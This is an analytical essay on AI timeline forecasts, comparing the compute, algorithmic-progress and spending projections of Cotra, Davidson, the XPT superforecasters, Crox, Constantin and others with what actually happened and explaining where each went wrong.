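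Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) presents a version with eight parameters instead of 33. In the model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and then its yearly growth slows gradually from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058, roughly as in the AI Futures Project's projection. The number of human researchers doubles every year until 2029 and grows by 10% a year afterwards. AI never automates all of the research, and people remain the bottleneck on whatever it can't yet do. Even so, AI does 99% of AI research in 2032 in the median simulation.

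Kwa's slowdown is much milder than Nesov's. In his projection, compute grows by a factor of about 50 in the six years after 2029, compared with 7.5 if it grew 1.4 times a year. Most of his simulations reach 99% automation only a few years after growth begins to slow. In his sensitivity analysis, the date depends little on how much labour matters relative to compute, but he attributes this to both growing fast, so the result may not hold if one of them stops growing.

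Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless somebody deliberately slows progress or it hits a wall. He describes a wall as something like growth in compute and staff slowing around 2030, with no breakthroughs and no new way to turn spending into better models. Nesov describes a similar case, so the two disagree more about how likely a hard slowdown is than about what it would do.

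They also differ from Whitfill and colleagues on what limits research. Automated researchers can't do much with a fixed supply of chips if every good idea needs a large experiment, but a slowdown in compute slows them less if they can choose experiments better or learn as much from smaller ones. Past algorithmic improvements depended on scale, which favours Whitfill and colleagues' view, though nobody has yet had enough automated researchers to test this.

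### A full distribution of dates

Matthew Barnett gave a full probability distribution over dates in the 2023 essay for Epoch AI. He thought R was probably around 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude, the same shape as the illustrative distribution. He expected TAI within 15 years if no war, depression or heavy regulation delayed it. His median was about 20 years away once he allowed for such delays and for errors in his reasoning. These dates use Epoch AI's growth-based definition of TAI.

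| TAI before | Barnett's probability | Average points a year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 18% | |
| 2035 | 34% | 3.2 |
| 2040 | 43% | 1.8 |
| 2045 | 50% | 1.4 |
| 2050 | 54% | 0.8 |
| 2060 | 61% | 0.7 |
| 2070 | 66% | 0.5 |
| 2080 | 71% | 0.5 |
| 2090 | 74% | 0.3 |
| 2100 | 78% | 0.4 |

The distribution has the shape that a spending slowdown would produce. The most likely year for TAI is 2029, sixteen years before the median, and the probability assigned to each later year falls quickly and then flattens out. Part of the fall occurs because less probability remains, but the chance of TAI in a given year if it hasn't already arrived also falls, from about 4% in the early 2030s to between 1% and 2% after 2050.

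Barnett drew the curve to reflect his overall judgement, so no formula connects it to R, S and P. He changed it slightly after readers criticised an earlier version, which he came to think had put too little probability on the years before 2030. His figures can't be split into p, a and b, and the 22% left after 2100 includes both cases in which nobody can ever afford R and long delays for any other reason.

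He gave TAI only about a 1% chance of arriving within four years of May 2023, mainly because the world would need many more chips to run it. He therefore expected the years since then to pass without TAI, and the fact that they have gives little reason to change his later figures.

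## Where past estimates went wrong

In the early 2020s, forecasters estimated where spending, price-performance and algorithms would stand by about 2025 and how fast each would grow. The table compares estimates from Cotra's report, Davidson's model and the XPT superforecasters with what happened.

| Input | Forecast | Made in | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar, 2025 | Cotra: 4 × 10¹⁷ | 2020 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ (H100) to 2.3 × 10¹⁸ (Blackwell) | 3 to 6 times too low |
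| FLOP per dollar, 2025 | Cotra: 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 2022 | The same | 1.7 to 3.5 times too high |
| FLOP per dollar, 2024 | XPT: 7 × 10¹⁷ | 2022 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ (H100) | 1.5 times too low |
| Yearly growth in price-performance | Cotra: 1.32 times | 2020 | About 1.4 times | Slightly too low |
| Yearly growth in price-performance | XPT: 1.18 times | 2022 | About 1.4 times | Too low |
| Cost of the largest run, 2025 | Cotra: $1 billion | 2020 | About $470 million | 2 times too high |
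| Cost of the largest run, 2024 | XPT: $35 million | 2022 | About $400 million | 11 times too low |
| Yearly gain from algorithms | Cotra: 1.2 to 1.4 times | 2020 | About 3 times | Too low by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 every year |
| Yearly gain from algorithms | XPT: 1.5 times | 2022 | About 3 times | Too low by a factor of 2 every year |
| Yearly growth in effective compute | Davidson: 2.5 times | 2023 | 11 to 12 times | Too low by a factor of 4 to 5 every year |

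The outcomes for prices and costs count only the share of the chips' four-year life that a training run uses. The H100 price assumes $47,000 per chip, the middle of Nesov's range. At that price, training Grok 4 cost about $470 million. The $400 million figure is Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 and presumably trained mostly in 2024.

An error in a yearly rate distorts a forecast far more than an error of the same size in a starting value. Cotra expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost twice what it did, which doubled her estimate of affordable compute for that year. Her yearly rate of algorithmic progress was also off by a factor of about two, but that error compounds to a factor of about 150 over six years.

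The superforecasters' worst error was on spending. Developers probably passed the $300 million that their median forecasts imply for 2050 as early as 2024.

### One value for an uncertain rate

Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of her model. Her main source, the image-recognition study, implied a gain of 1.7 times a year. She also had figures for software that solves optimisation problems (a halving every 13 months) and a colleague's summary of six older fields (13 to 36 months). She chose a slower rate than her main source gave because she expected slower progress towards a transformative model than on narrow benchmarks.

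That adjustment accounts for only about 30% of the error on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from her evidence, since even a halving every 13 months is a gain of only 1.9 times a year. Scott Alexander's 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten explains why that evidence gave too low an estimate. Later research found that measured progress differs by an order of magnitude between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, and hard ones. Her evidence came from image recognition, which was an easy task compared with training the most capable models.

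Using a range of rates would have helped more than further reading, since hardly any other studies existed in 2020. Over ten years, efficiency grows 14-fold at 1.3 times a year, about 600-fold at 1.9 times, and 59,000-fold at 3 times. A forecaster who gave each of these rates some weight would have seen that this input could change the answer by a factor of more than 1,000 within a decade. As it was, Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

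Alexander seems wrong to think that correcting this one rate would have brought her forecast very close to current ones, because her model also set floors below which R could not fall. In her projection, R was already near those floors by 2050. Reaching them by 2030 would raise her probability for that year from 8% only to somewhere in the teens, by a rough calculation, and would bring her median date forward by years rather than decades. To get a median near 2030, she would also have needed much lower floors or a lower R.

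The estimate of "about 3 times" is itself uncertain, because it comes from a limited number of language models and the method cannot fully separate better algorithms from better training data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most of the gains depend on scale. If so, no single yearly rate describes them.

Since 2024 developers have also improved their models by letting them compute longer before answering. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released earlier the same year. This method can look like a gain in training efficiency when some of the compute has moved from training to running the model. Alexander considers the effect too small to matter for a forecast that spans twelve orders of magnitude. That is reasonable for Cotra's dates, but the effect still makes the measured rate harder to interpret.

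### Rerunning Davidson's model

Alexander took his figures from John Crox's early 2025 evaluation of Davidson's model. He attributes the model's AGI date of 2030 to Crox's use of Epoch AI's measured growth rates. But Crox also made a second change, and the growth rates alone do not produce a 2030 date.

| Settings | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original | About 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | Late 2034 |
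| A lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Crox then worked out three scenarios by hand instead of using the interactive model, with growth slowing in two of them. The three scenarios reach full automation in 2026, in 2027 or 2028, and in about 2035. His estimate of "around 2030" is an average of the three.

The lower requirement depends on a judgement about what AI could already do. Crox estimated that the best systems of late 2024 had used about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms, and could automate 2.5% of the work in AI research and development. Davidson's model puts six orders of magnitude between automating 1% of tasks and automating all of them, so a system at 2.5% would need about 5.3 orders of magnitude more compute to automate everything. That gives a requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP, compared with the 10³⁶ Davidson had assumed.

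Crox chose 2.5% from a range of 1% to 10%, which he admits is hard to base on data. His best evidence was a set of research-engineering tasks from METR, on which AI systems scored about as well as people when both had roughly four hours. Choosing 1% instead would raise the requirement less than threefold, and the width of the gap matters more. With 1% and a gap of eight orders of magnitude, as in his slowest scenario, the requirement is 10³⁵.

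Crox did not publish a run that changes only the rate of algorithmic progress, but a simple calculation shows roughly how much the result depends on that rate. Suppose effective compute starts at 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2024 and grows at a constant rate, with no help from AI in research.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Reaches 10³⁶ | Reaches 2 × 10³² |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (Davidson's original) | 2047 | 2038 |
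| 5.8 times (only algorithms corrected) | 2036 | 2031 |
| 5.2 times (only physical compute corrected) | 2037 | 2032 |
| 12 times (both corrected) | 2033 | 2029 |

Correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress brings the date forward by 11 years with the high requirement and by 7 with the low one. Correcting the estimate of physical compute brings it forward by almost as much. So the early date doesn't depend on the new algorithmic estimate alone, and anyone who rejects the date because they distrust that estimate still has to explain why compute will grow more slowly than it has.

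This also conflicts with Alexander's conclusion that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and price-performance and badly wrong only on algorithms. Part of the disagreement arises because he gives 3.6 both as the actual yearly growth in physical compute and as the growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson had expected. The first use is consistent with his total, since 3.6 times a threefold gain from algorithms is about 10.7.

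The second figure does not match Crox, who gives 2.5 for Davidson's model. In the model's original settings, the share of world output spent on chips grows 19% a year, the share of chips used for training grows 55%, and the economy grows 3%, so physical compute grows by a factor of only 1.9 a year. Cotra's rates from 2025 onwards also multiply to about 2.4. She expected much faster growth in spending before 2025, which may be where the 3.6 comes from. Algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall in effective compute on Alexander's figures and just over half on Crox's.

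In Crox's middle scenario, the data centres that train the best models of 2027 cost about $10 billion. The systems that Nesov describes for 2026 cost $22 billion to $28 billion, and Crox has since agreed that his estimate was probably too low.

### Prices counted in different ways

Some apparent errors arose because forecasters were measuring different things. The XPT question was about the retail price of a widely used chip when it went on sale, while Cotra's 2022 figure used the lower price that large companies pay. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, this explains most of the gap between the two forecasts. Some superforecasters also used old data, so they predicted future prices higher than what buyers were already paying.

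The convention can even change whether a forecast looks too high or too low. The same post said in 2023 that price-performance had already overtaken both forecasts, so it must have used an Epoch AI estimate above 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. The figure for that year in Epoch AI's interactive model was 4 × 10¹⁷, about a tenth as much. Compared with the four-year prices in the table, Cotra's 2022 revision was too high rather than too low.

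Cotra forecast that the largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. This was the cost of the run itself, and it was about two times too high. Comparing it with the price of a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, which was $4 billion to $5 billion, makes it look four or five times too low. In 2022, Cotra had already become less confident that anyone would pay $1 billion by 2025, and her conservative forecast of $300 million was closer. She had also expected the most expensive run to be one that its developer never released, costing two to eight times as much as any public one. If such a run took place in 2025, her main forecast may have been right.

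Alexander lists the length of training runs as a factor that Cotra and Davidson ignored. Whether this was a mistake again depends on how S is defined. If S is the purchase price of a cluster, the forecaster has to include the length separately. If S is the cost of the share of the cluster's working life that the run uses, as in Cotra's framework, a longer run already has a higher S, and multiplying by its length would count it twice. Longer runs can also add only a limited amount of computing power, because a developer that trained one model for several years would finish with an outdated one.

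### A bottleneck that money could widen

Forecasts that growth would stop early have done worse than forecasts of steady growth. In Asterisk's *How Hardware Affects AI Progress* (2023), Sarah Constantin argued that memory might limit training long before chips stopped getting faster. Chips training the fastest models of the time spent about 60% of a run calculating and the rest moving data to and from memory.

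Memory bandwidth had grown only 30-fold in twenty years, while calculation speed had grown 90,000-fold. Constantin calculated that if bandwidth kept growing at that pace, training compute could grow by no more than 3 times by 2030 and 17 times by 2040 without the waiting time becoming too long. She compared this with the 631-fold growth by 2030 that recent trends implied, and wrote that GPT-5 would arrive in 2040 if bandwidth limited training in this way.

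Grok 4 used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4, and xAI released it in July 2025, little more than two years after GPT-4. That exceeds her limit for 2040 as well as the one for 2030. A formula for the waiting time shows what went wrong:

time spent moving data = (operations × data fetched per operation) ÷ (number of chips × bandwidth per chip)

Constantin's limits of 3 and 17 are roughly the growth in bandwidth per memory chip over 7 and 17 years. They leave out growth in the number of AI chips, each of which comes with its own memory. In Nesov's comparison, the number of chips in a system rose from 24,000 in 2022 to 100,000 in 2024. Bandwidth per chip grew about 30% a year in Del Sozzo and colleagues' series. Together, these increases raised total bandwidth about sevenfold in two years.

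Compute per run grew about 15-fold over the same period, so developers also had to roughly halve the data they fetched per operation. They could do this by reusing each number more often.

Constantin discussed most of these ways around the bottleneck. One was stacked memory, which has much higher bandwidth than ordinary memory but cost $120 per gigabyte instead of $3. Others were FlashAttention, which tripled the training speed of the small model GPT-2 by accessing memory less often, and better ways of dividing a model among many chips. She wrote that if such methods eased the bottleneck tenfold, compute could still grow by two to three orders of magnitude by 2030, which now looks like the better forecast.

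In her main calculation, she treated these improvements as one-time savings and assumed the price of stacked memory would deter buyers. Buyers paid it because memory that costs forty times as much is worth having if it keeps a far more expensive cluster busy. Manufacturers also expanded production, and the total computing power of the AI chips they sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Whether a bottleneck will last depends partly on what removing it would cost and how much buyers would gain. A shortage that money can fix in three years justifies pushing a forecast back by about three years, while a physical limit such as the minimum energy per switch may justify projecting an end to the improvement.

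According to figures cited in Asterisk, the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and has since risen to levels last seen around 2005. Yet Nvidia's data-centre chips kept getting faster per dollar, partly because they used lower-precision numbers and specialised circuits. The end of this one trend within Moore's law was therefore a poor guide to when computation would stop getting cheaper.

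### A ceiling set without regard to revenue

Another forecast from 2023 put the practical limit on spending at $10 billion to $20 billion per model. It was based on the annual profit of Apple, the most profitable technology company, which was about $100 billion. It assumed that no company could spend more than its whole profit on one model, which made $100 billion the hard limit. The practical limit was much lower because a company would want to train several models and would not risk everything on one. The forecast concluded that explosive growth in compute would last only a few more years.

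No known run has broken this cap. A 3.5-month run on one of the largest systems of 2026 costs about $2 billion, counting only the share of the chips' life that it uses. Buying the whole system already costs more than $20 billion. If the cost of a run grows 2.35-fold a year, as the cost of the largest systems has since 2024, it will reach $10 billion to $20 billion in about two to three years, which is high enough to test the cap.

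The reasoning behind the cap has already failed. It assumed that a company could spend at most one year's profit and that this profit would stay constant. Amazon alone plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, more than twice the supposed hard limit for one model, and investors are paying for much of what AI companies build. OpenAI's recurring revenue, reportedly near $70 billion a year, comes from a business that barely existed when the forecast appeared. Revenue from one model helps pay for the next, so a limit based on profits rises as models earn more.

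The forecast was also inconsistent about its cap of $10 billion to $20 billion. Its long-range projection multiplied the $100 million cost of a large model in 2023 by 19,000 to get $1.9 trillion in 2043, and called that reasonable. The cap can only have applied to the next few years, so it was a claim about how quickly AI would become profitable.

Estimates that ignore revenue can set the ceiling on spending too high as well as too low. If customers want much less AI than investors expect, spending could stop growing well below 1% of GDP.

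### What a few years cannot test

The date of transformative AI is still unknown, so nobody can yet check the forecasts of that date. Alexander calls Cotra's date in the 2050s about twenty years too late, but he is comparing it with current opinion, which he says ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. A rerun of Davidson's model gives 2030, which agrees with that opinion, but the two aren't fully independent because the people who hold the opinion have seen the growth rates used in the rerun.

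The years since 2020 also provide little evidence about most of the distribution for R. They count against the lowest values, but they do not show whether the evolution anchor should have had 10% of the weight or none. Alexander reports that dropping every anchor except a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the dates, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, so a correct date would not show that the weights were right. The feasibility probability is more sensitive to the weights because it depends on how much weight lies above the final level of affordable compute.

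Nearly all the evidence comes from one investment boom. Most of the errors on growth rates were in the same direction, but the measured rates that would correct them cannot be extrapolated far. At 2.35-fold growth a year, a $2 billion run becomes a $300 billion run in about six years. The measured rate was a better guide to 2025 than Cotra's, but it cannot hold for long under any of the ceilings considered earlier.

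If algorithms have tripled in efficiency every year since 2020, Cotra's lower limits on R are probably too high, unless much of the measured gain came from something other than algorithms.

The limits on hardware and spending have not been tested in this way. Constantin cites a prediction by Paolo Gargini, who chaired the chip industry's roadmap organisation, that printing circuits with light will reach its limit around 2029. Even if he is right, price-performance could keep rising, as it did after transistors stopped getting cheaper. At 40% growth a year from the Blackwell price, a dollar would buy 10²² FLOP, the lower maximum, in about 2051 and 10²⁴, the higher one, in about 2065. Unless growth slows well before it reaches the limit, both maximums lead to the same predictions for the next 25 years.
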